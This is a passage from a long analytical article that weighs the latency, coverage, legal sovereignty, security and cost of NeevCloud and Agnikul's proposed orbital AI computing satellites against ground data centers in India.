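The chip in orbit cuts signal travel time by less than 40 ms but takes six seconds longer to compute the answer. NeevCloud could close that gap by flying faster chips, but the same power would run fewer of them. Even then, the user would save less than 40 ms on a two-second answer, too little to notice. In a remote part of Africa, 5,000 km from the nearest suitable data center, the saving might be 80 ms.

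Sorting images suits the satellite better, but each picture has to reach it first. Uploading a 500-kilobyte photo at 20 megabits per second takes 200 ms, whether the computer is in orbit or in Indore.

### How often a satellite is in view

For a minimum elevation e, the area that a satellite can serve extends from the point beneath it through an angle λ, measured at the Earth's center:

cos(λ + e) = R cos e / (R + h)

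share of the Earth in view = (1 − cos λ) / 2

At an altitude of 500 km and a minimum elevation of 10°, λ is 14.1° and the satellite covers 1.5 percent of the Earth's surface. That area is a circle about 3,100 km across, nearly as wide as India is long. A pass lasts at most seven and a half minutes. From 350 km, the satellite covers only 0.9 percent of the surface, and a pass lasts less than six minutes.

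The space analyst Girish Linganna told The Week that one computer in low orbit "can serve an entire continent". From an altitude of 500 km, a satellite can serve a circle about the size of Australia, the smallest continent, or a sixth the size of Asia, and it passes out of range of any given place within minutes.

NeevCloud could improve coverage of India by choosing orbits that stay near India's latitudes. The table compares satellites spread evenly over the Earth with satellites in orbits tilted 30° to the equator, as seen from Nagpur, in central India. The figures for 40 satellites are based on random spacing, so careful spacing would give somewhat better coverage.

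| Satellites at 500 km | Average place, even spread | Nagpur, orbits tilted 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 minutes a day | 43 minutes a day |
| 40 | 45% of the time | 70% of the time |
| 600 | Always, with about 9 in view | Always, with about 18 in view |

A single satellite would be out of reach for more than 23 hours a day. Over a one-month trial, someone in Nagpur could use it for about 22 hours in total, minus any time NeevCloud lost to checks and to low power in the Earth's shadow. The short passes also cast doubt on the published workload of ten million calls a day. If all the customers were near Nagpur, those calls would have to arrive within 43 minutes of contact, or almost 3,900 a second. The satellite could come close to its advertised total only by serving people around the world.

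The 30 to 40 satellites planned for 2027 could not cover the whole Earth at once, even if perfectly spaced, because each covers 1.5 percent of the surface and 40 would cover at most 60 percent. Six hundred would be enough for the uninterrupted coverage that Kumar describes. But satellites in the tilted orbits that help India would never serve anyone beyond about 44° north or south, which excludes most of Europe.

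Dawn–dusk orbits would avoid the power shortage at night but put the satellites far from users at noon and midnight. Troch and colleagues calculate that someone 10,000 km from such an orbit would face a delay of 80 ms if other satellites relayed the signal, or 150 ms if it went by cable to a ground station near the orbit. Users in India would be somewhat closer, with a delay of about 55 to 70 ms by relay. NeevCloud would therefore lose most of its speed advantage in these orbits.

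### Passing work between satellites

A user who stays online for longer than one pass must switch to another satellite. This handover is routine for internet satellites, which only relay data. A satellite that runs a language model would also have to transfer the data it holds in memory for each conversation. If each conversation takes up 130 megabytes, transferring 1,000 conversations over a laser link at 2.5 gigabits per second would take about seven minutes, which is as long as the pass.

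NeevCloud could avoid this by sending only the text, a few kilobytes per conversation, and having the next satellite process it again. That would use computing time and energy at every handover. The first satellite could instead keep the conversation and relay its answers through neighboring satellites, but the delay would grow as it moved away from the user.

Links between satellites also let idle ones help busy ones. Oceans cover about 70 percent of the Earth, so at any moment many satellites would have few customers below them. In the statement W.Media reported, NeevCloud argued that orbit reduces the duplication of GPUs across local data centers. Without links, orbit increases duplication, because the company would need at least 67 satellites to keep one in view of every place. A linked satellite over the Pacific could work for users in India, but the data would again have to travel a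 long distance.

The satellites couldn't easily combine to run a large model. Troch and colleagues studied two ways of splitting one. In the first, one satellite processes the prompt and sends its working memory to another, which generates the answer. This can work with the satellites 1,000 km apart if the laser link is fast enough. In the second, two satellites share the work on every layer of the model and exchange data at each one. For a model with 94 layers, placing the satellites 100 km apart adds 63 ms per token and limits each user to about 16 tokens a second. Six hundred satellites spread around the Earth would be about 1,000 km apart, so each token would take more than half a second with the second method. Google plans to fly its satellites a few hundred meters apart for this reason, but satellites that close together cover hardly more ground than one.

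### Terminals, spectrum and ground stations

Customers could connect to NeevCloud's satellites most directly through a dish that tracks them across the sky, like Starlink's. Each customer would need one, unless the satellites carried antennas large enough to reach ordinary phones. NeevCloud would also need spectrum (the right to use particular radio frequencies without interference) and permission from every country where it had customers. India's telecommunications department asks operators of low-orbit networks applying for provisional spectrum to list separate frequencies for their links to users and to gateways, the large ground stations that connect satellites to the internet (DoT, 2024). Starlink waited from 2022 until June 2025 for its Indian license.

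NeevCloud's blog post instead lists ground stations as the part that will "connect orbital network to users". AI Nexus Daily's *Startup Wants to Run AI Inference From Space* (2026) describes a similar design from a startup called Orbital. A request would go from a data center on Earth to a ground station, then up to a satellite and across laser links to a free GPU.

This means customers don't need a dish, but it also removes the speed advantage, because the request has already reached a building with power and a fiber connection. A GPU in that building could start work at once, while using one in orbit adds the time it takes for the signal to go up and the answer to come down.

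Ground stations are also a bottleneck. According to *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a satellite can reach a station only in short, scattered windows, and small operators have to rent capacity because they can't afford a dense network. NeevCloud could rent capacity in India from Dhruva Space, which offers this service according to *Dhruva Space’s Satellite Technology Is Reshaping Agriculture, Cities, and Disaster Response*, a page from the government policy body NITI Aayog. To keep every satellite in contact without laser links, NeevCloud would need at least 67 stations evenly spaced around the world, most of them at sea.

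The data rate needed depends on the task. Ten million short text calls spread over a day need only about 5 megabits per second, while the same number of 500-kilobyte photos need about 460. Live video for 100,000 users, at 2 megabits per second each, would need 200 gigabits per second from one satellite.

NeevCloud also has to send its software up to orbit. Uploading a 4-gigabyte AI model at 76 megabits per second would take a full seven-minute pass. Operators can shorten later updates by sending only what has changed. *AI Infrastructure in Space* describes a system on a Chinese satellite that cut the time for sending updates by 57 percent on average.

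Sen acknowledged to Computer Weekly that the service relies on a chain of space links and ground stations. News9Live reported plans for a global network of stations that would work with GPUs on the ground. But in their published accounts, the companies don't describe a terminal, name a frequency, give a data rate or mention applying for spectrum, so outsiders can't check how a customer would connect.

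### Which uses would benefit

Computing in orbit could save the most time on satellite images. Agnikul's Moin SPM told Padmanabhan that it could deliver information "within minutes of an event, rather than hours", and *Space Computing*, a product page from the chipmaker NVIDIA, makes almost the same claim. Most of the time saved comes from not having to wait for a ground station and then download huge files. *Communication-Efficient Collaborative LLM Inference over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) found that sharing the analysis among several satellites cut the delay by 42 percent with a fast 800-megabit downlink, and by more with slower links, compared with sending every image to the ground.

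Getting answers "within minutes" also requires a camera over the right place. If the next imaging satellite passes over a flood six hours after it starts, computing in orbit can't remove that delay. NeevCloud also faces competition from companies that already have cameras in orbit, since they can add a chip to their next satellites. According to *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026), a consortium with money from the United Arab Emirates plans 50 imaging satellites on which customers could choose an AI model to analyze the pictures. In India, the imaging company Pixxel and the AI developer Sarvam are also starting with analysis close to the source, Outlook Business reports.

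Disaster zones would benefit mainly through those images. A rescue team could receive a map of flooded roads as soon as a satellite made it, and a map is small enough to send over a slow link. If the flood has also destroyed the local phone network, the team would need a satellite terminal, but with one it could reach a data center in another city almost as quickly as a chip in orbit.

The same is true of ships. A coast guard could use an orbital computer to find vessels that have switched off their tracking signals, then send their positions directly to a patrol boat. When a sailor in mid-ocean asks a chatbot a question, an ordinary satellite link to a ground data center adds perhaps 50 ms to an answer that already takes seconds.

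Drones and self-driving cars need onboard chips, which can respond in milliseconds without a radio link. Fast responses matter because a car at 100 km/h moves almost 6 m in 200 ms. An uninterrupted connection matters more, and a tunnel or tall building can block the satellite signal. The self-driving car that Linganna promises in The Week, one that works "anywhere on Earth with perfect responsiveness", therefore can't depend on a computer in orbit.

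A camera at a border post or on a patrol drone can use a small built-in chip to detect movement and send only an alert, which takes far less spectrum than sending continuous video to orbit. Satellites are more useful for spotting changes over a wide area, such as a new road or a row of parked vehicles, where a delay of a few minutes seldom matters. Speed is therefore not a good reason for an army to want its computers in orbit, though there may be others.

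Factories have the weakest case. They have power and a fixed location, and a server in the building can respond in about a millisecond.

In remote surgery, the critical delay is between the surgeon's hands and the instruments, and moving an AI data center into orbit doesn't shorten it. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a fiber connection with a total delay of about 155 ms, so a transatlantic operation was possible without a 15 ms response. An AI system that helps guide the instruments should run in the operating room, where a lost signal can't interrupt it.

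Village clinics and farmers can use a satellite link to reach AI running in data centers on the ground. A doctor who waits ten seconds for an opinion on an X-ray won't notice an extra 50 ms, and a forecast of tomorrow's weather is just as useful a fifth of a second later. Troch and colleagues consider a few hundred extra milliseconds acceptable for chat. They are more concerned about AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, because each step may need data from the ground. If the model is in orbit and the agent makes 50 such requests one after another, a delay of 80 ms each adds four seconds. Keeping the model next to the data would be faster, and for most business software that means a data center on the ground.

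## Whether orbit keeps AI under Indian control

Agnikul and NeevCloud's other main argument for orbit is that it keeps AI under Indian control. Sen told Computer Weekly that AI services such as village health posts and border surveillance should not depend on "foreign compute that can simply be switched off". Agnikul's Moin SPM told Padmanabhan that sovereignty also "extends to who controls access to the infrastructure in orbit", so India should avoid relying on foreign launch companies for critical missions. Ravichandran told PTI in March that a data center in orbit is hard to reach, which helps keep its data confidential.

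Foreign technology companies can cut off Indian customers. In July 2025, the American company Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the European Union had put Nayara under sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

People use "sovereign" computing to mean at least five things:

- The data stays inside the country.
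- The country's own law governs the machines and the people who run them.
- A domestic company or the government owns the machines.
- Nobody abroad can switch them off.
- Domestic companies designed and made the parts.

No country has all five. An interviewee in Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, said that no nation is yet fully sovereign in AI and cited the Brookings Institution's view that countries manage their dependencies instead. So a satellite is worth having for this purpose if it removes a dependency that a data center in India would not.

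### Whose law applies in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) forbids any country to claim territory in space, but it lets the country that registers a satellite keep "jurisdiction and control" over it. A satellite on India's register would stay under Indian law while it passed over China or the United States, much as a ship on the high seas stays under the law of the country whose flag it flies.

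The treaty also makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. If a satellite damages another country's property, the country that launched it is liable. The Indian government therefore has strong reasons to monitor NeevCloud's fleet closely.

Indian companies must apply to register the space objects they own, whichever country launches them, according to the International Bar Association's *India's space start-up revolution*. TakeMe2Space's 2028 pair can therefore come under Indian jurisdiction even though SpaceX will launch it.

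An Indian rocket protects against a different problem, a foreign launch company that refuses to fly. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the satellite internet company OneWeb lost its Russian launches, and 36 of its satellites were stuck at the launch site. That October, an Indian rocket launched another 36, according to the Indian government summary *Vikram-1* (Press Information Bureau, 2026). Moin SPM's argument is strong here, but it supports Indian rockets in general, not only Agnikul's. ISRO already flies several, and Skyroot, another Indian startup, designed its Vikram-1 to carry 350 kg to low orbit.

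Indian jurisdiction over a satellite also doesn't protect its operator from pressure from other countries. If NeevCloud borrows money, opens offices or sells services abroad, as it hopes to, foreign courts and sanctions can affect it.

### Permission from the Indian government

The Indian Space Policy of 2023 opened all parts of the space business to private companies. Under detailed norms issued in 2024, every company needs permission from IN-SPACe, the Indian National Space Promotion and Authorisation Centre, before it does anything in space. The agency had issued 133 authorizations by June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Odisha Diary's *Dr. Jitendra Singh Informs Parliament that Private Space Sector Gains Strong Momentum* (2026) reports that the minister in charge of space gave Parliament a figure of 105 for private companies.

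The norms have separate categories for orbital launches, for equipment hosted on someone else's spacecraft and for satellites that do neither communications nor imaging, according to a presentation published by IAFI, an Indian telecommunications body. Agnikul would need permission for the launch and probably for the converted stage, while NeevCloud's module appears to count as hosted equipment. Further categories would apply if the project added a radio service for customers or a camera.

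Chambers' *Space Law 2026* (2026), a guide by the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, puts the usual wait at 75 to 120 days and notes that the agency encourages companies to apply six months ahead. For a June 2027 launch, the companies would apply in December 2026. They must insure against damage to others and reimburse the government for any claim against India, with no upper limit.

These rules give the Indian government a great deal of control. IN-SPACe can suspend or cancel an authorization on national security grounds, inspect the company's premises and demand the data that passes between a satellite and its control center. These powers would reassure the defense ministry, but a foreign customer might see them as the same risk that Sen wants to remove for Indians, with India in control.

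The rules do less to keep the companies in Indian hands. Only Indian entities can apply, but a foreign company can qualify through an Indian subsidiary. Foreigners may own up to 74 percent of a satellite operator, or 49 percent of a rocket company, without government approval, and more with it. Foreign customers can raise similar concerns. CNA's *India's space startups are going global* (2026) reported that an Indian satellite startup's expansion of its defense work in the United States prompted questions about whether that work could influence its projects for the Indian government.

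India still has no space act. The government first proposed one in 2017, but industry and independent analysts criticized the bill heavily and it never passed. According to LiveLaw's *India's Space Law Vacuum*, a new draft was with the ministries for consultation and still needed the Cabinet's approval before it could go to Parliament. Chambers describes the draft as awaiting public comments. Parliament's next session runs only from 21 to 30 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*, so the first converted stage will most likely fly under the present norms. The government can change those norms without a vote in Parliament, so they are a weak basis for a fleet that would take years to build and pay for.

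### Personal and financial data in orbit

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, applies to personal data that a company processes in India. It also applies abroad if the company offers goods or services to people in India. NeevCloud would therefore have to obey the act when it served Indian users, even though its satellites wouldn't be in India. Chambers expects the act to be fully in force by May 2027, about when Agnikul hopes to launch.

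India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to particular countries or territories. Orbit is neither, so a list of banned countries would not cover a satellite, though it could cover a ground station in one of them. But the rules under the act also let the government forbid the largest handlers of personal data from sending specified kinds outside Indian territory. Registering a satellite in India gives the country jurisdiction over it but does not make it Indian territory, so on a plain reading such a ban would stop those companies from sending that data to NeevCloud's satellites.

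India's 2021 mapping guidelines raise the same issue. Only Indian entities may own map data more accurate than a set threshold, and they must store and process it in India. An orbital computer that made precise maps of a border might break this rule even if every company involved was Indian. Sending down a short alert, such as a count of trucks, would probably be easier, because the separate controls on satellite imagery apply to the raw data.

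Banks, among the companies' intended customers, also face strict rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies* (2026) describes the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, as requiring local processing and storage. Its 2018 order requires companies to store payment data only in India. The RBI later explained that companies may process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within a day. NeevCloud could fit within that exception if it kept nothing in orbit. This would be harder for TakeMe2Space, which, according to Business Standard, markets orbital storage to banks and plans 100 terabytes of it for its 2028 mission.

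The government could solve most of this problem by declaring that a satellite on India's register counts as being in India. Until it does, a bank that wants to be sure its data counts as stored in India is safer using a data center in Mumbai. The problem is smaller for defense customers because the privacy act lets the government exempt its own agencies for security reasons.

### Foreign chips

NeevCloud will probably use foreign-designed AI chips. India has no factory that can make advanced AI processors, and the small modules that would suit the satellite's power supply come mostly from American companies. TakeMe2Space chose Nvidia for its pair. In his November interview with Business Standard, Ravichandran invited "semiconductor majors" to build GPU stacks and bring them to Agnikul, and he did not limit the invitation to Indian companies.

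Agnikul seems to use "sovereign" mainly to mean control over building and launching satellites. In July 2026 it signed a memorandum with ICEYE, a European maker of radar satellites, to explore building and launching them in India. Ravichandran said that private Indian satellites had previously meant "piecing together foreign technology" on timelines the country did not control, according to Prokerala's *Agnikul Cosmos, ICEYE sign pact to develop India's SAR earth observation systems* (2026). He called for sovereign capabilities while signing up a foreign partner to provide the expertise, which is a reasonable way to manage a dependency but does not remove it.

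The United States controls exports of AI chips partly by their speed. The main measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall under the strictest controls, as do some dense designs that score 1,600 or more. The H100 scores almost 16,000. A 25-watt module that would suit NeevCloud scores only a few hundred, so these controls should not stop the company from buying 500 of them.

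Even large chips have reached India in quantity, but American policy can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to India and most other countries. A new administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

The plan could face stricter American controls for two reasons. Sen has said he wants radiation hardening, and American rules treat hardened chips as more sensitive than ordinary ones. American law has also long treated help with fitting a spacecraft to a foreign launch vehicle as a defense service that needs government approval. Agnikul's design puts the computers on the rocket stage itself, so an American chipmaker whose engineers helped with the work might need that approval. It probably would not need it if Agnikul's own staff fitted chips bought off the shelf.

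A chip embargo would affect an orbital fleet sooner than a data center on the ground, although nobody can take back a chip already in orbit. Six hundred satellites with 500 chips each would need 300,000 chips, and NeevCloud would have to replace 60,000 to 100,000 of them a year because each would last only three to five years. Without new supplies, the whole fleet would be gone in about five years. Engineers at a data center on the ground can keep old servers running longer, move parts between them and buy spares in advance.

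### Attacks on the satellites

Ravichandran is right that nobody can walk into a satellite and steal a disk, but spies rarely need to, because a satellite's signals spread over a wide area. In 2025, researchers in California and Maryland used about $800 of equipment to pick up unencrypted phone calls, text messages and military traffic from communications satellites. NeevCloud can prevent this with encryption, as it could on the ground. But the chips must normally decrypt a request before processing it, so anyone who takes control of the computer can read the data.

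Jamming is simpler. A jammer 5 km from a user is a hundred times closer than a satellite 500 km overhead, so at the same power and with the same kind of antenna, the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times as strong. A dish that points at the sky blocks most of the jamming, but a small antenna on a drone or a soldier's radio has much less protection. Armies jam most heavily near contested borders, where the companies want to offer their service.

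An attacker can also get in through equipment on the ground. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers entered a management network of the satellite internet company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe without tampering with the satellite. NeevCloud would send commands, software and AI models up from the ground, so someone who stole its passwords and encryption keys could shut down the fleet or replace its models with altered ones.

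Indian law sets stricter security rules for ground equipment than for satellites. Ground operators must carry out security audits, keep logs and report attacks. The government's 2026 cybersecurity guidelines for space also cover encryption, the integrity of onboard software and intrusion detection, but they are only advisory, according to Chambers.

If NeevCloud used only ground stations in India, it could contact a single satellite for less than an hour a day, and an intruder might go unnoticed for many hours. Stations abroad would shorten the gaps between contacts but put part of the system under foreign law. A company that wants control stations abroad must show IN-SPACe that they don't threaten national security. Laser links between satellites would let NeevCloud keep all its stations in India, but neither company has said the first satellite will have them.

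Missiles can reach these heights too. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Russia's 2021 test was at about 480 km, within the range Agnikul plans to use. Losing one satellite out of 600 would reduce NeevCloud's capacity by less than 0.2 percent, although the fragments could hit others. An enemy would be more likely to try jamming or hacking first, because both are cheaper and easier to deny.

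### Control from the ground

India is already building the main alternative, data centers on the ground. The government's IndiaAI program offers computing on tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and the Indian cloud company Yotta has more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for its sites near Mumbai and Delhi, according to Nvidia. At about 1.4 kW each, Yotta's chips alone would draw 28 MW, three to five times as much as 600 satellites like NeevCloud's first.

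American AI companies have also begun to process Indian customers' data in India. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would do so through Amazon's cloud service, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). OpenAI followed on 12 November, starting with its GPT-6 Luna model. Customers need an agreement under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data, they can't use its hosted tools, and the guarantee doesn't cover system data or other companies' services, according to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026).

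| | NeevCloud's satellites | Indian company's data center in India | American company's service in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of processing | Orbit, outside Indian territory | India | India |
| Law over the operator | Indian | Indian | Indian and American |
| Control of the service | NeevCloud and Agnikul | Indian company | American company |
| Who could cut it off | Indian government, jammers, hackers | Indian government, hackers | The company, either government, hackers |
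| Origin of the AI chips | Probably foreign | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign |

For a bank or a financial technology startup, OpenAI's service may be enough, since it meets the location requirement and gives access to a far better model than a 30-watt chip can run. But it doesn't address Sen's worry, because OpenAI could still withdraw the service, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the data is stored.

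An Indian data center running a model with downloadable weights answers that worry much better, because the developer can't switch off the operator's copy from abroad. The satellite would offer the same protection, but it does no better than the Indian data center on any of the five meanings of sovereignty, and it does worse on location. NeevCloud could sell this kind of control from its existing sites in India.

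### What orbit adds

The satellites' advantage is their reach beyond India's borders and networks. Sen told NDTV that the service was for border areas, ships, drones and people without connections. The treaty leaves space free for every country to use, so India needs no other country's permission to fly a computer over the Atlantic. A ship there could send it a request and receive the answer without using a foreign cable, ground station or data center.

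India can already provide part of that reach. In November 2025, ISRO launched CMS-03, a communications satellite for the Indian Navy. A warship in the Indian Ocean can use a satellite of that kind to reach a data center in India, with Indian operators at each step. The request and the reply each travel about 36,000 km up and back down, which takes roughly half a second in total, but the ship can use a much larger AI model. An orbital computer would be most useful outside the area that India's communications satellites cover.

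Computing in orbit could also help with images of distant places. An Indian imaging satellite over South America is far from any station in India. If it analyzed its images on board and sent a short result through a relay satellite, India could get the answer without using a foreign station. Punit Badeka, co-founder of the Indian company EON Space Labs, told Computer Weekly that space infrastructure under domestic control would reduce India's reliance on foreign satellite imagery. That reduction would come mainly from Indian cameras in orbit, and NeevCloud has not announced any.

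Kumar describes a broader aim of enabling India to store and process data regardless of the infrastructure on the ground. A constellation could provide a backup for a few small, urgent tasks if an earthquake or an attack cut India's cables. But it would still depend on the ground for control stations, replacement satellites and a working launch site.

Computer Weekly mentions reports that India's Department of Space and ISRO, the space agency it oversees, are exploring whether orbital data centers are feasible, but it gives no date, budget or findings. The reported purpose is to process and store satellite and communications data. NeevCloud's plan is broader and includes answering ordinary AI requests from the ground, which is the hardest part to justify.

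## What computing in orbit would cost in money and emissions

The companies priced their first satellite at about $1 million, or ₹8–10 crore. Vishwakarma, who reported the figure, did not say what it covers. That amount is plausible for the computers but low for a complete 15 kW satellite, and it almost certainly leaves out the launch.

### What $1 million can buy

The whole budget would allow $2,000 for each of the 500 chips, but it must also cover the rest of the satellite. The estimate Sen gave NDTV for the hardware, several crore rupees, would be between a third and three-quarters of the budget if "several" means three to six. Nvidia originally sold the 25-watt Jetson Orin NX for about $600 in bulk. At that price, 500 would cost $300,000, or roughly ₹3 crore, which fits Sen's estimate.

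That leaves about $700,000 for circuit boards, solar panels, batteries, radiators, a radio, ground tests and staff. Panels with the most efficient satellite cells usually cost more than $100 a watt, so 15 kW of them would cost at least $1.5 million. To stay within budget, NeevCloud would need cheaper silicon cells, or Agnikul would have to pay for the panels as part of its rocket stage.

Agnikul gives no launch price in its July summary of the business. India's Department of Science and Technology says Agnibaan's launch cost is the same for payloads from 30 to 300 kg, presumably meaning the cost per kilogram.

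The closest guide is Skyroot's Vikram-1, a rocket of similar size. Skyroot's chief executive expected to earn at least $4 million per launch, or about $11,000 per kilogram with a full 350 kg load, according to Outlook Business' *India’s average rocket launch cost stood at $13,302 per kg*. *15 000 долларов за килограмм* (Jin, 2026), an article in the Russian technology press, put the figure at $15,000 per kilogram. The American company Rocket Lab had 49 launches under contract for $509.7 million in late 2025, the trade publication Payload reported. That is about $10 million each, though the contracts may cover more than one type of rocket.

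Each NeevCloud satellite needs its own launch. At Vikram-1's price, that would add $4 million and bring the total to $5 million.

Agnikul may be able to charge less. NITI Aayog's *Agnikul’s 3D-Printed Rocket Redefines India’s Space Ambitions* (2025) credits the company's technology with a sixfold cost reduction. If that applies only to the engines, and engines make up a third of a rocket's cost, the whole rocket would be about 28 percent cheaper. A $4 million launch would then cost $2.9 million, still almost three times the price of the satellite.

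The $1 million makes more sense for the first flight alone. Agnikul has to test its rocket anyway, so it can carry NeevCloud's module at little extra cost. On later flights, somebody has to pay for the rocket. The price of those satellites would also have to cover part of the ₹510 crore plant that Business Standard reported in November. The plant would add less than ₹1 crore to the cost of each satellite if 600 were built, but almost ₹13 crore, more than the cost of the satellite itself, if only 40 were.

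### The same power on the ground

Data center companies compare costs per kilowatt of computing power. Turyshev estimates that buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for AI cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the computers. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. That leaves about $15,000 to $25,000 per kilowatt for everything else, which is within Turyshev's range.

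| | Cost per kW |
|---|---|
| Ground data center, without chips | $10,000–40,000 |
| Ground data center, with chips | $50,000–60,000 |
| NeevCloud's satellite at $1 million | $67,000–100,000 |
| The same satellite with a $4 million launch | $333,000–500,000 |

At the companies' price, the satellite costs up to twice as much per kilowatt as a ground data center, and roughly six to ten times as much with the launch included. The owner of a ground site can also replace the chips after five years and keep the building, the cooling and the grid connection, while NeevCloud would have to replace everything.

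The Week reported that the partnership "significantly slashes capital expenditure and deployment costs". That may be true compared with buying a separate satellite to carry the same computers, but it isn't true compared with renting space for one rack in Indore.

### What free sunlight is worth

A 15 kW load that runs without a break for five years uses

15 kW × 8,760 hours × 5 = 657,000 kWh

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Indian industry pays, that electricity costs about $53,000. NeevCloud would save much less on the first flight, which is due to last one to three months, or if its chips ran only in sunlight.

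| Time in orbit | Electricity saved, full power throughout | Electricity saved, full power only in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2,600 | $1,600 |
| 3 years | $32,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 years | $53,000 | $33,000 |

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. By Huang's figures, 15 kW of ground capacity costs $750,000 to $900,000 to build and equip, so five years of power is about 6 percent of the total. Free energy in orbit couldn't save more than that, even if orbit added no other costs.

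Sunlight is also expensive to collect in orbit. A panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy per year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. But a satellite panel that costs $100 a watt is at least 100 times as expensive per watt as a solar farm on the ground, which costs about $1 a watt or less.

Cheaper launches would greatly narrow the gap but not close it. The next table uses 350 kg, the heaviest published figure for NeevCloud's satellite, and leaves out the 100 kg platform, an omission that favors the plan.

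| Launch price per kg | Cost to launch 350 kg | Compared with $53,000 of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| About $11,000 (Vikram-1) | $4 million | 76 times as much |
| $3,360 (a full Falcon 9) | $1.2 million | 22 times as much |
| $200 (Google's target) | $70,000 | 1.3 times as much |
| $60 (Starship, each part used 10 times) | $21,000 | 0.4 times as much |

The launch would cost less than the electricity only at launch prices below about $150 per kilogram, or $93 if the chips ran only in sunlight. NeevCloud would still have to pay for the satellite. The $700,000 left after buying the chips is 13 times the value of the electricity, so the plan wouldn't pay for itself through energy even if Agnikul launched the satellite for free.

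A fairer comparison would also count the cost of the ground facilities the satellite replaces, which is $150,000 to $600,000 for 15 kW at Turyshev's prices. This saving is much larger than the saving on electricity, but the two together are still less than $700,000.

Water is an even smaller part of the budget. Starcloud's Philip Johnston told O'Callaghan that computing in orbit avoids having to "boil off huge amounts of fresh water". A ground site that evaporates a typical 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour would use about 1.2 million liters for this load over five years, or about half an Olympic swimming pool. An industrial customer would pay roughly $1,000 for that much water. Ground operators can also use closed cooling loops that consume very little water.

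### What the cost models assume

Google's estimated launch price of $200 per kilogram comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They divided the launch cost of existing satellites by the satellites' solar power and working life. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite with the same mass per kilowatt as the second-generation Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, roughly comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers spend on power. Designs with more mass per kilowatt would cost up to $7,500.

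The team projected the $200 from SpaceX's history, in which the price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubled. If that trend continued and SpaceX flew its Starship rocket about 180 times a year, the price would fall below $200 by about 2035. With 70 percent fewer flights, it would be about $300. The team also estimated Starship's costs from its published specifications, at $60 per kilogram or less if SpaceX used each component ten times and $15 or less if it reached its goal of a hundred uses.

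This comparison covers only launch and electricity. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite and is, by its own description, not a full economic analysis. It shows that launch could stop being the main obstacle, but not that an orbital data center would be cheaper overall.

Turyshev's model is more skeptical because it counts the cost of building the satellite too. To compete with a ground data center, an orbital one must satisfy

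(launch cost + building cost per kg) × kg per kW + communications + operations ≤ ground cost per kW

This comparison excludes the cost of chips both in orbit and on the ground. A satellite that needs 40 kg per kilowatt can compete with a ground facility that costs $10,000 per kilowatt only if launch and construction together cost no more than $250 per kilogram. If the ground facility costs $40,000 per kilowatt, the limit rises to $1,000. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 at $74 million for up to 22,000 kg, or about $3,360 per kilogram at full load, so launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times the limit. Vikram-1's price per kilogram is 11 to 44 times the limit.

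Failures and aging raise the cost further. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, computing over a five-year life costs 27 percent more than with no failures. If chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year, the increase is 93 percent, because a satellite keeps the chips it was launched with.

Sending data to and from a satellite can cost more than the electricity saved by computing in orbit. In one of Turyshev's examples, customers exchange 15 gigabytes with the satellite for each kilowatt-hour of computing. NeevCloud would come close to that ratio if each of its ten million daily calls sent a 500-kilobyte photo. Even at one cent per gigabyte, sending those photos would cost about $18,000 a year, while the satellite would save at most $10,500 a year in electricity. Ten million short text calls would avoid this problem because they total only about 54 gigabytes a day.

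Supporters of orbital computing can answer that Turyshev relies on today's prices. SpaceX builds both its rockets and its satellites, so it pays less than the list price for a launch and can spread design costs over thousands of units. Turyshev accepts that such savings would change the result, and his formula allows for them. The disagreement is mainly about how far and when costs will fall.

Their other reply is that a large data center may wait years for a grid connection. Turyshev notes that this delay often limits growth in the United States more than the total supply of energy does. A company that loses billions of dollars in sales while it waits might pay extra for power in orbit. Sen likewise told Computer Weekly that power is the primary bottleneck for data centers. But the bottleneck affects sites that need tens or hundreds of megawatts. NeevCloud can plug in a 15 kW rack at either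 of its existing sites, and even 600 satellites like the first would replace only 6–9 MW, the load of a fairly small data center.

SpaceX's spending suggests that orbital data centers won't replace those on the ground soon. The company has the cheapest access to space of any company and plans a vast fleet of orbital computers. But on 12 November, the day before Agnikul signed its plant deal, SpaceX announced plans to invest more than $74 billion in two AI computing campuses in Texas and Arizona, Business Standard reported.

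### Why a small rocket changes the result

The physics in these models applies to Agnikul's satellite, but the launch prices do not. A kilowatt of computing needs about the same area of solar panel and radiator whichever rocket launches it.

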